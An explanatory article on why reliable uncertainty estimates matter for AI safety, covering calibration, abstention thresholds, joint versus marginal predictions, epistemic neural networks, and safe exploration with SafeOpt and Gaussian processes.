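# Why reliable uncertainty estimates matter for safe exploration and deployment decisions

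## What an uncertainty estimate is and how it changes an action

An uncertainty estimate is a probability or range that expresses how wrong a prediction may be. A medical classifier might attach one to a diagnosis, and a robot to the likely result of its next movement. These estimates matter for safety because an agent in an unfamiliar situation can proceed, test cautiously, ask a person, or stop. The best choice depends on what is uncertain and how much harm a mistake would do.

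*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought this concern into AI safety with a list of research problems, two of which involve uncertainty estimates. One is safe exploration, which means trying new actions in order to learn while keeping to a safety constraint throughout. A learner has to try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and a robot helicopter that does this carelessly can crash. Amodei and colleagues thought even a little prior knowledge should help, since it is enough to tell someone that reading a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying one. The other problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it now meets. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and often reports high confidence in its errors. Amodei and colleagues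 wanted a system under shift to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input.

The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems. Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers uncertainty estimates. Its example of shift is a self-driving car trained on San Francisco's roads that encounters snow in Boston. Rudner and Toner warn that nobody can verify in advance that a system's uncertainty estimates will be reliable in untested conditions. This complicates a release decision, a developer's or operator's decision about whether to put a system into service and with what permissions, because systems in service encounter new conditions.

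### Chance and ignorance

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the example of a coin that a stranger has just handed over. Even if the coin is exactly fair, nobody can predict the next flip, no matter how much they practice. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from chance in the outcome itself. The new owner also does not know whether the coin is fair, but a thousand flips would come close to settling that. This second kind of uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data can reduce it.

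The usual way to separate the two in numbers relies on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and a fair flip has 1. Take all the models that remain plausible given the data and average their predictions, weighting each model by its plausibility. The entropy of that average splits exactly into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected noise within each model + disagreement among the models

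In symbols, with θ for a model's parameters, x for the input and y for the outcome, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as

H(E_θ[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x).

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters. It is zero when every plausible model makes the same prediction. Three coins illustrate the split. Each has a 50% chance of heads as far as its owner can tell, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit for each coin.

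| What the owner knows | Expected noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| It favours one side 90% of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Both faces are the same, with heads and tails equally likely | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The formula is exact, but its inputs are a choice. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two classes of object that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once the learner has a second. The uncertainty that seemed irreducible was due to the missing measurement.

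Researchers have also criticized the measure itself. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found incoherencies in both terms and questioned whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) recounts from earlier work that the disagreement term does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, where one would most want it to. The same paper cites evidence that existing estimators do little better than random once the outcome involves a fair amount of real chance. The problem is more basic for language models, because a deployed model is a single set of parameters and has no other model to disagree with. Lin and colleagues point out that applying the formula literally therefore gives zero epistemic uncertainty and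 counts all missing knowledge as noise. Asking whether more data would help is still useful for any uncertainty, but a numerical answer deserves some suspicion.

### Calibration, and a forecaster who is calibrated and useless

A system is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. Rudner and Toner describe a system that reads eye scans. If it is calibrated, eight in ten of the retinas to which it gives an 80% chance of disease are diseased. Formally, calibration means that Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every p that the system states, where c is the stated probability and Y = 1 when the event happens.

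Expected calibration error and the Brier score are two measures that recur in this literature. To compute expected calibration error, an analyst sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a system assigns 90% to each of a hundred answers and gets 70 right, then assigns 60% to each of another hundred and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.1. The choice of bins affects the result, and Lin and colleagues warn that it can change which method ranks best. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. For an event given 80%, the squared difference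 is 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 500 would cause harm. One forecaster gives every action a 5% chance of harm. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero, but its estimates don't show which actions to avoid. A second forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, gives 8,000 of the actions a 0.5% chance of harm, and 40 of them turn out harmful. It gives the other 2,000 a 23% chance, and 460 of them turn out harmful.

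Expected calibration error is the same for both forecasters, but the Brier score is 0.0475 for the constant forecaster and 0.0394 for the rival. The Brier score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating risky cases from safe ones (which statisticians call resolution), plus a term fixed by the base rate. The miscalibration penalty is zero for both forecasters and the base rate is the same, so the whole difference of 0.0081 comes from resolution.

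Some methods give a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to build sets that contain the true outcome at a guaranteed rate, provided that new cases resemble the held-out ones. A weather service could use it to issue temperature ranges that contain the day's maximum 95% of the time, and a wide range would signal more uncertainty than a narrow one. The basic guarantee is an average over cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast it with a much stronger guarantee of 95% for each particular kind of case, which is what a patient with a test result would want. Rudner and Toner observe that the resemblance condition fails in the situations where models tend to fail and people most want a warning.

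### When to act

Let an action gain 1 if all goes well and lose 99 if harm follows, while refusing gives 0. If p is the probability of harm, acting has an expected value of

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 99 = 1 − 100p,

which is positive only when p is below 1%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the same rule for question answering. If a wrong answer costs L and a right one earns 1, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). A penalty of 99 gives a threshold of 99%.

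Suppose the agent states a 0.5% chance of harm when the true chance is 5%. It calculates an expected value of +0.5 and acts, but the true expected value is −4. If it instead states 5% when the true chance is 0.5%, it refuses and forgoes an expected gain of 0.5. The same tenfold error therefore loses eight times as much when the agent underestimates the chance of harm as when it overestimates it. The gap can be much larger, because with these payoffs a needless refusal never forgoes more than 1, while a mistaken action can lose 99.

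Overconfidence is also harder to notice than underconfidence. If the true risk is 5% per action, ten independent actions will all pass without harm about 60% of the time, leaving a record that looks excellent. But needless refusals of this size lose more in total than the mistaken actions if they are more than eight times as common. An error affects the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, which an average over all predictions may not reveal. For example, an agent that states 3% when the truth is 30% refuses either way.

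The forecaster who always states 5% leads the agent to refuse all 10,000 actions, for a total of 0. With the other forecaster's estimates, the agent takes the 8,000 actions rated at 0.5%, each worth 0.5 in expectation, for a total of 4,000. Forty of those actions cause harm. The total already subtracts 99 for each harm, but someone had to choose that figure. An operator who would not accept forty harms, whatever the benefit, needs a separate limit on harm, because expected value does not set one.

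So far only the size of the probability has counted, and its source has not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede as much: an agent that must decide on the spot may have no use for the distinction between chance and ignorance. It matters once the agent can delay, or do something to find out more. Suppose the 5% is pure chance, so that every attempt carries a fresh one-in-twenty risk. No test will bring that below 1%, and the agent should refuse. Suppose instead that the action is either always safe or always harmful, and the agent gives the harmful case 5%. A free, harmless test that reveals which is true would let it act 95% of the time, and the option is worth 0.95. The ignorant agent should test, where the agent facing pure chance should walk away, though both state the same 5%. (The two cases also differ over repeated attempts, since in the case of ignorance all of them succeed or fail together,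 and a probability for one attempt taken by itself cannot express that.)

### Whether the action follows the estimate

All of this assumes that the agent applies the rule to its own estimate. Researchers can check this in language models by stating the penalty in the prompt and counting how often the model declines to answer.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, did this with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The models answered nearly everything at every penalty. The team then applied the threshold to each model's reported confidence, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set, this improved the average score of all ten models listed. Wang and colleagues read this as a gap between information and action, and there plainly is one. But even with the correct rule, all ten scores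 stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The reported confidence was far too high, with expected calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. The models had bad estimates and also failed to act on them, so fixing one problem would have left the other.

Other experiments found a stronger connection. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Low initial confidence predicted abstention far better than the alternative explanations they tested. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, boosting the internal activity associated with confidence reduced abstention, and suppressing it increased abstention. Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold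 rose, though not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by always abstaining.

A model may well decline the questions it is least confident about but use a different confidence cutoff from the one the stakes call for, which would fit most of these results. The clearest evidence about the cutoff comes from Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tested small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Limiting the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that wording in place, raising the required probability of being right from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon gave the models the probability, so they didn't have to estimate it, they barely responded to the threshold. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the prompt's wording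 and be weak evidence of caution.

A model's accuracy is also not a reliable sign that it will hold back when unsure. Among late-2026 models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods).

An operator can instead apply the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did, which at least guarantees that a stricter threshold never leads to more answers. The quality of those answers still depends on the estimate. Moon calibrated such a filter on one set of trivia questions and used it on another. At a threshold of 75%, the filter scored worse than simply instructing the model to answer or abstain.

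## Why separate predictions are not enough

The owner of the coins described earlier knows that one is fair and that another has the same face on both sides, but doesn't know whether that face is heads or tails. From what the owner knows, each of these two coins has a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. The predictions for the two coins differ only when the owner predicts two tosses together.

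| Result | Fair coin | Coin with identical faces |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 50% | 50% |
| Heads twice | 25% | 50% |
| One head and one tail | 50% | 0% |
| Tails twice | 25% | 50% |

The top row gives marginal predictions, which are probability distributions over single outcomes. The rows below it make up a joint prediction, a distribution over several outcomes together, including how they depend on one another. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) argues that many decisions need the joint prediction, although most machine learning research scores only marginal ones. The paper's example is a coin with a two-in-three chance of heads. One agent treats the tosses as independent, and another believes that the coin always lands the same way. Both give tails a probability of one in three on a single toss. For ten tails in a row, however, the first agent's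 probability is 1 in 59,049, while the second's is still one in three.

A joint prediction also contains what the agent expects to learn. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a second head after a first is the probability of both divided by the probability of the first. For the fair coin this is 25%/50%, or 50%, so seeing the first toss doesn't change the prediction for the second. For the coin with identical faces it is 50%/50%, or 100%. An agent can therefore work out before a test whether the result would change its predictions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. If a network gives each a 50% chance because people disagree about the drawing, one person's label reveals little about the next person's. But if it does so only because it hasn't yet learned how people label the drawing, one label settles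 the question.

Dependence can matter even when the agent has no chance to learn. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films to a user of unknown type. One film is almost certain to please the first type of user and displease the second, and another does the reverse. Two milder films each have a 73% chance of pleasing one type and a 50% chance of pleasing the other. Judged separately, each mild film looks better, with a 62% chance of pleasing the user against 50% for each divisive film. But a user who gets both mild films will dislike both more than 10% of the time, while almost every user who gets both divisive films will like one of them.

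### Which arm to test

The standard model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses one of K actions, or arms, and sees whether it pays. The usual score is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. Over T steps,

Regret(T) = Σ E[p* − p(A_t)],

where p* is the best arm's chance of paying and p(A_t) is that of the arm chosen at step t.

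In the bandit problem that Wen and colleagues use, the agent knows that every arm but the last gives a reward half the time. The last arm either always gives a reward or never does, with equal probability. The best plan is to pull the last arm once, stay with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switch to any other arm. The agent then loses an average of half a reward, once, if the last arm never gives one, and nothing if it always does, so its expected regret is 0.25 however long it continues. An agent that never tries the last arm loses an average of half a reward at every step if that arm always gives one, so its expected regret is 250 after 1,000 steps.

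Perfect marginal predictions do not help an agent find the better plan, because the prediction for every arm is 50%. The agent can find the last arm only by luck, which takes a number of steps proportional to K. Its prediction for that arm will change after one pull, but the marginal predictions don't show this beforehand.

A separate ignorance score for each arm, such as the disagreement among plausible models, would be enough for this bandit. But these scores do not show whether testing one arm would also resolve the uncertainty about others, and in a large space of actions most of the useful knowledge is about such connections.

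Wen and colleagues also show that an agent can need joint information even when it only has to make marginal predictions. Suppose data arrive one item at a time and the agent updates its parameters at each step without going back over old data, as neural networks usually do in training. If the agent's total error from some step onward is at most ε, its parameters at that step must retain all but at most ε nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) of the information in past data about the joint distribution of future outcomes. In the coin example, an agent that has stored only "50%" cannot tell how far to move its prediction after the first toss.

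### How much a decision can lose

To turn this into a guarantee, Wen and colleagues measure error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let P be the best prediction anyone could make from the agent's data and P̂ the agent's own prediction. For each possible combination of outcomes y, the divergence weights the log of their ratio by P:

d = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / P̂(y)).

It is zero when the two predictions agree. Now let the agent choose the action that looks best under P̂, with rewards between 0 and 1 that depend on the outcomes in question. Proposition 2.1 of the paper states that

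expected reward ≥ best achievable expected reward − √(2d),

where d is the average joint error. The proof is short. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, no action's expected reward under P̂ can differ from its expected reward under P by more than √(d/2). The agent can overrate its chosen action by that much and underrate the best action by that much, and twice √(d/2) is √(2d).

A joint error of 0.005 nats therefore limits the loss to 0.1. If an agent treats two tosses of the coin whose two faces are identical as independent, its joint error is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The bound on its loss is then 1.18, which is uninformative because it exceeds the range of rewards.

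The guarantee is much harder to use when harm is severe. The earlier payoffs of +1 for a success, 0 for refusing and −99 for a harm become 1, 0.99 and 0 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Acting can then gain at most 0.01 over refusing, so a decision within 0.01 of the best could still lose that entire gain. To guarantee a loss smaller than 0.01, the joint error would have to be below 0.00005 nats.

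Accurate marginal predictions, which cover each label separately, do not guarantee good decisions. Osband and colleagues prove in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that an agent with perfect marginal predictions can do no better than one that acts at random. Their example uses a set of labels that are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability. The agent bets on each label and earns most when half its bets are right, so betting +1 on half the labels and −1 on the rest always earns the full reward of 1. An agent that multiplies its marginal predictions treats the labels as independent, so every set of bets looks equally good to it and it chooses at random. It earns 0.5 on average with two labels and 0.9 with ten, so random choice is not always bad in this example.

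For bandits, Wen and colleagues analyse a form of Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. At each step the agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that world. Their version requires only that the agent can generate imagined results. It imagines τ rounds of results for all K arms, infers from them how often each arm might pay, and picks the best. If the joint error over those τ rounds is at most ε on average at every step, Theorem 5.1 gives

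Regret(T) ≤ √(½ K T log K) + (K / √(2τ)) T + √(2ε) T.

The table works this out for 10 arms and 10,000 steps, with τ = 100,000 and ε = 0.005.

| Term | Where the loss comes from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| √(½ K T log K) | Learning which arm is best, even with ideal predictions | 339 |
| (K / √(2τ)) T | Imagining only a limited number of rounds | 224 |
| √(2ε) T | Errors in the joint prediction | 1,000 |

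The learning term grows only with the square root of time, so its average per step shrinks toward zero. The other two terms grow in proportion to time. If an agent's joint predictions never improve, their error may keep hurting its performance at every step.

The theorem is useful only for long joint predictions. With τ = 10 in this example, the middle term alone exceeds 2 per step, but an agent can lose at most 1 per step. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it does not prove that an agent with poor joint predictions will do badly.

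### A hundred uses with a 1% risk each

The same applies to harm. Suppose an operator plans to use a system 100 times, and each use has a 1% chance of causing harm. The harms might be independent accidents, or they might all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether the system misreads a particular setting, so that either every use is harmful or none is. An intermediate case is a system with a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes one use in ten harmful.

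| | Independent harms | Possible fault that harms one use in ten | One shared fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in one use | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harms in 100 uses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one harm | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of harm in the next use, after 1 clean trial | 1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Chance of harm in the next use, after 50 clean trials | 1% | 0.006% | 0% |

The expected number of harms is the same in every column because expectations add up whether or not the events depend on one another, but everything else an operator would want to know differs. As with the 5% risk earlier, a trial run provides no new information if the harms occur by pure chance at a known rate, but a single contained trial shows whether they will occur if they share one cause. The possible fault needs a longer trial because one clean run barely changes the estimate, while fifty nearly rule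 the fault out.

Which case is worst depends on how many accidents the operator could withstand. Independent harms are worst for an operator who would have to withdraw the system after a single accident, because at least one accident is more likely than not. If the operator could survive a few accidents but not a hundred, the shared cause is worst, because it has a 1% chance of producing 100 harms, whereas independent harms have only about a 0.05% chance of exceeding five.

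A calibration check on single uses may not distinguish these cases, because a forecaster who always states a 1% chance of failure is calibrated across many systems of each type. The steps of one long task can also depend on one another in this way, as can the failures in a set of safety tests.

### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that measures how well neural networks make joint predictions. It generates classification problems from random neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each input is a pair of numbers and each label is one of two classes. A method trains on between 1 and 1,000 examples, at one of three noise levels, and then predicts new labels. Because the benchmark generates the problems, the true probabilities are known, and researchers can compute the error for one label and for ten labels together.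 The researchers tuned seven methods and averaged the errors.

| Method | How it represents uncertainty | Error on one label | Error on ten labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Uses a single network's probabilities | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | Trains several networks from different random starts | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | Switches off random units at each prediction | 0.128 | 1.347 |
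| Bayes by Backprop | Learns a probability distribution for each weight | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | Generates many sets of weights from random inputs, with a prior function | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | Adds a fixed random network to each member | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | Keeps many snapshots from a noisy training run | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost equally well when predicting single labels. When they predict ten labels together, the error of the ensemble with prior functions is 26% lower than the plain network's, while the ordinary ensemble's is less than 1% lower. By expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, the plain network would have looked the best of the seven methods, at 0.078, and the ensemble with prior functions the worst, at 0.085.

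Osband and colleagues then tested the methods on decisions, using bandits with 1,000 actions. Each action was a point in a 50-dimensional space, and a random network determined how often it produced a reward. They ran Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps with beliefs from six of the methods, leaving out Langevin dynamics because it needed far too much computation. Methods with better joint scores on the small benchmark had markedly lower regret on these larger problems, whereas marginal scores had no significant correlation with regret. When the team varied the width and activation function of the networks that generated the problems, the ranking of methods by joint score also stayed much the same, while the ranking by marginal score sometimes reversed.

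This result supports the theory. It is also independent evidence, because the regret theorem gives no guarantee for ten-step predictions with 1,000 arms. But the sample is only six methods, and the correlation rests largely on the gap between the two that use prior functions and the four that do not. Some of those two methods' success in both tests may also be due to correct assumptions, which a designer would rarely have in practice. The ensemble's prior functions came from the same random process that generated the problems, and the hypermodel's came from a similar one.

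### Prior functions

An ensemble makes a joint prediction by multiplying probabilities within each member and then averaging across members. Suppose a coin has the same face on both sides, but we don't know which face. One member gives heads a probability of 100% on every toss, and another gives tails 100%. Each member multiplies its own probabilities, and the average gives 50% to two heads and 50% to two tails, which is correct. If the ensemble averaged first, it would give heads 50% on each toss and two heads 25%.

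This works only if the members disagree where data are missing. Ordinary ensemble members start from different random weights, but they often end up with similar predictions even far from the training examples. Adding a prior function is a way to keep them apart. Each member k outputs the sum

f_k(x) = g_k(x) + p_k(x),

where g_k is a network that trains as usual and p_k is a random network that never changes. Suppose a training example has the target value 1. If one member's fixed part outputs 0.7 there, its trainable part learns to output 0.3. If another's outputs −0.4, its trainable part learns 1.4. Both members now agree on that example. Far from the data, the trainable parts have had no reason to cancel the fixed ones, so the sums differ. In the testbed this helped most when training data were scarce, and the benefit grew with the number of labels in the joint prediction.

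The cost of an ensemble grows with the number of its members, which is a serious problem for large models. Osband and colleagues therefore proposed the epistemic neural network, a network that takes an extra random input, the epistemic index z. If the prediction changes as z changes, the network is uncertain in a way that more data could resolve. If the prediction stays at 50% for every z, the uncertainty is due to chance. The joint prediction for inputs x₁ to x_τ is the average over z of the product of the separate predictions:

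P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) = E_z[p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z)].

Any ensemble fits this description, with z as the member's number. The team also designed the epinet, a small network that attaches to a large one. It takes the large network's internal features and z as input, and adds a correction made of a trainable part and a fixed prior function. This needs less computation than an ensemble because the large network runs only once per input, however many values of z the agent tries.

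### The objection that joint scores add little

*Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020) reported that joint scores on random batches of test points were almost useless, because the quality of the marginal predictions determined them almost entirely. Random points also tend to lie far apart, so their outcomes hardly depend on one another.

Wang, Sun and Grosse found evidence that dependence matters when they tested models on choosing which data to collect to improve predictions at known points. Models that predicted the dependence between points more accurately tended to choose better, with a correlation of 0.76. In ordinary data collection, which used only the uncertainty at each point, performance appeared unrelated to how accurate that uncertainty was. Dropout estimated dependence worst overall on real datasets, although it scored well on marginal predictions, which treat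 each point separately. They therefore proposed a different score, which gives every model the same marginal predictions so that only the predicted correlations differ. It uses batches of points whose outcomes are strongly related.

Wen and colleagues replied that a low joint error guarantees good decisions and a low marginal error does not. That is true, but it does not answer the practical complaint, because a measure that is right in principle can still fail to separate good models from bad ones in a test small enough to be practical. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) largely concede this in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*. They imagine a bag of coins with unknown biases. If a test draws 10 tosses at random from 1,000 coins, the chance that any coin is drawn twice is only about 4%. An agent that treats all tosses as independent will score nearly as well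 as an ideal one, though it can never learn which coins to prefer. In a simple classification problem with five or more input dimensions, even batches of 10,000 random points did not separate an ideal agent from an uninformed one by a factor of two. The Neural Testbed had avoided the problem only because its inputs have two dimensions.

Their remedy is dyadic sampling, which picks two inputs at random and draws all ten test points from them. Repeating inputs shows whether the agent expects the same thing to happen again. The test needs at least two different inputs because, with only one, an agent that expects everything to go the same way would score perfectly. Dyadic sampling showed clear differences between methods with about the same marginal scores, on real datasets too. The two groups now agree that a random sample of cases can miss shared causes almost entirely, so testers have to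 include related cases on purpose.

### Larger networks, molecules and language models

*Epistemic Neural Networks* applied dyadic sampling to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained an ensemble of 100 image classifiers and compared it with a single classifier plus an epinet. Adding the epinet hardly changed the single classifier's marginal scores, but the combination had a better joint score than the whole ensemble, with fewer parameters than two ensemble members. Because an agent could exploit exact copies of a photograph, the team repeated the test with randomly cropped and flipped copies, and the ranking stayed the same. Both tests measured only prediction and did not involve decisions.

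Most of the evidence so far comes from one group at DeepMind, but Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) applied the method at a drug company, Terray Therapeutics, in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*. Chemists test molecules in batches, and a good batch contains varied designs instead of 25 near copies of one promising design. In tests on artificial data, epinets with different prior functions had similar marginal scores but clearly different joint scores. The best joint scores came from a prior function pretrained on simulated data.

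The team then simulated a search for molecules that block EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers. Each of the 50 rounds tested 25 molecules from a pool of 46,000. With the pretrained prior function, the epinet's ten best finds were 9.0 times as potent as those from random selection, compared with 5.9 times for an epinet with a simple linear prior function. A greedy search, which always took the molecules with the highest predicted potency, had ten best finds that were 2.8 times as potent as random selection's. The leading epinets needed about a fifth as many rounds to match the greedy search's best molecule.

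The greedy search used no uncertainty, so beating it does not show that joint predictions in particular are responsible. The comparison between prior functions is better evidence, but the gain there is smaller. It also has the testbed's weakness, because most of the molecules were artificial, with potencies from a random process similar to the one that trained the winning prior function. In a separate search of 50,000 molecules from the company's own library, with measured results, drawing 10 samples from the joint prediction instead of 5,000 made the search less efficient. This links performance more directly to the joint prediction.

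Reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to get from language models. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* calls ensembles impractical for large models, and *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that current methods often mix uncertainty due to ignorance with uncertainty due to chance and require repeated runs of the same large model. Researchers have responded by representing uncertainty in only a small part of the model. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) uses a small ensemble of adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model, and steers a search for new solutions towards areas where they disagree.

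The largest result comes from another Google DeepMind paper, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). *Efficient Exploration at Scale* trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on choices between pairs of responses. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those choices and included an ensemble of 100 small networks with prior functions. The language model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and the algorithm selected the pair on which the ensemble disagreed most for a rater to compare. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater might well choose each of two answers with the same meaning half the time, so an algorithm that looked for probabilities near 50% could waste queries on such pairs.

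This method matched standard training on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. The paper's projected thousandfold gain at a million choices is an extrapolation. Part of the measured gain came from updating the model continuously, which helped considerably even without uncertainty estimates. A larger model trained on real human choices simulated the raters. Asghari and colleagues did not compare joint with marginal scores, so their result supports asking raters about cases where the model lacks knowledge, but does not show how much the quality of the joint prediction contributed.

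### Lost reward and harm

These decision experiments all measured lost reward or slower progress, not harm. The testbed measured missed reward, the molecular searches measured potency, and Asghari and colleagues measured how often a simulated rater preferred the new model's answers. A bad choice lost the agent a little time or reward, and the agent could try again.

Suppose the last arm of the earlier bandit instead gives a reward of either 1 every time or −99 every time, with equal probability. A single pull then has an expected reward of −49. Thompson sampling still pulls that arm half the time at the first step, because the arm is the best choice in half the worlds it might draw. If the arm turns out to be harmful, the agent never pulls it again. Over 50,000 steps, the harm adds only about 0.002 per step to the agent's regret, so its performance looks excellent by that measure.

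The agent's joint prediction in this example is perfect, and it shows that a single trial would resolve the uncertainty. That is a good reason to run a trial where nobody can suffer the loss of 99. But Thompson sampling doesn't restrict where a trial takes place or how large a loss it may cause.

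## How confidence bounds keep exploration inside a safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) proposed SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Unlike Thompson sampling, this algorithm tries an action only after certifying it as safe. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best setting by fitting a probabilistic model to past trials and using the model to choose the next one.

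One application is therapy for spinal cord injuries, in which implanted electrodes stimulate the spine. Some electrode settings strengthen the response of the leg muscles, while bad ones set back rehabilitation and are often painful. A doctor cannot predict the effect of every setting, but can start from one known to be safe and move gradually to similar ones.

Each action x has an unknown value f(x), and a trial returns that value plus some noise. The agent looks for an action with a high value, but every action it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. Later versions of SafeOpt use separate functions for reward and safety. Each trial starts afresh, so SafeOpt does not cover cases where one action changes which actions are possible next.

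The agent needs a starting set of actions already known to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change from one action to a similar one. A model of f provides everything else the agent needs.

### Gaussian processes

The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the values of f at any group of inputs as jointly normal, so it gives a joint prediction. A covariance function k(x, x′) determines how strongly the values at two inputs depend on each other. A common choice is

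k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

which is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for inputs that are several times ℓ apart. The length scale ℓ expresses how far a measurement should influence predictions about other inputs.

Suppose an engineer can run a robot arm at settings 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 or 4.0, and a score below 0 means that the arm damages itself. The engineer knows only that 1.0 is safe. Before any trial, the model gives every score a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The length scale is 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.01. A trial at 1.0 then returns a score of 1.01. If k is the covariance between 1.0 and another setting, the model's new prediction for that setting has

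mean = k × 1.01 / (1 + 0.01) and variance = 1 − k² / (1 + 0.01).

| Setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 1.7 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 4.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The trial greatly reduces uncertainty about nearby settings but barely reduces it at 4.0. However, as long as the covariance function stays fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the agent has measured, not on the scores, so a surprising score moves the prediction without widening the interval around it. If the engineer chose too long a length scale, the intervals will stay too narrow whatever scores the agent measures.

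### Certifying a new setting

SafeOpt turns the prediction into an interval,

μ(x) ± β σ(x),

where μ(x) is the predicted value, σ(x) is its standard deviation and β controls the width. Take β = 5 for now. The lower end of the interval at setting 1.0 is 1.00 − 5 × 0.10 = 0.50. SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ if some setting x in the safe set satisfies

lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h.

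Let L be 1, so that the score changes by at most 1 per unit of the setting. The threshold h is 0.

- Setting 1.4 is 0.4 away, and 0.50 − 0.4 = 0.10. SafeOpt certifies it.
- Setting 1.7 is 0.7 away, and 0.50 − 0.7 = −0.20. SafeOpt does not certify it.

Setting 1.7 may well be safe, since its predicted score is 0.78. The agent just can't rule out damage yet.

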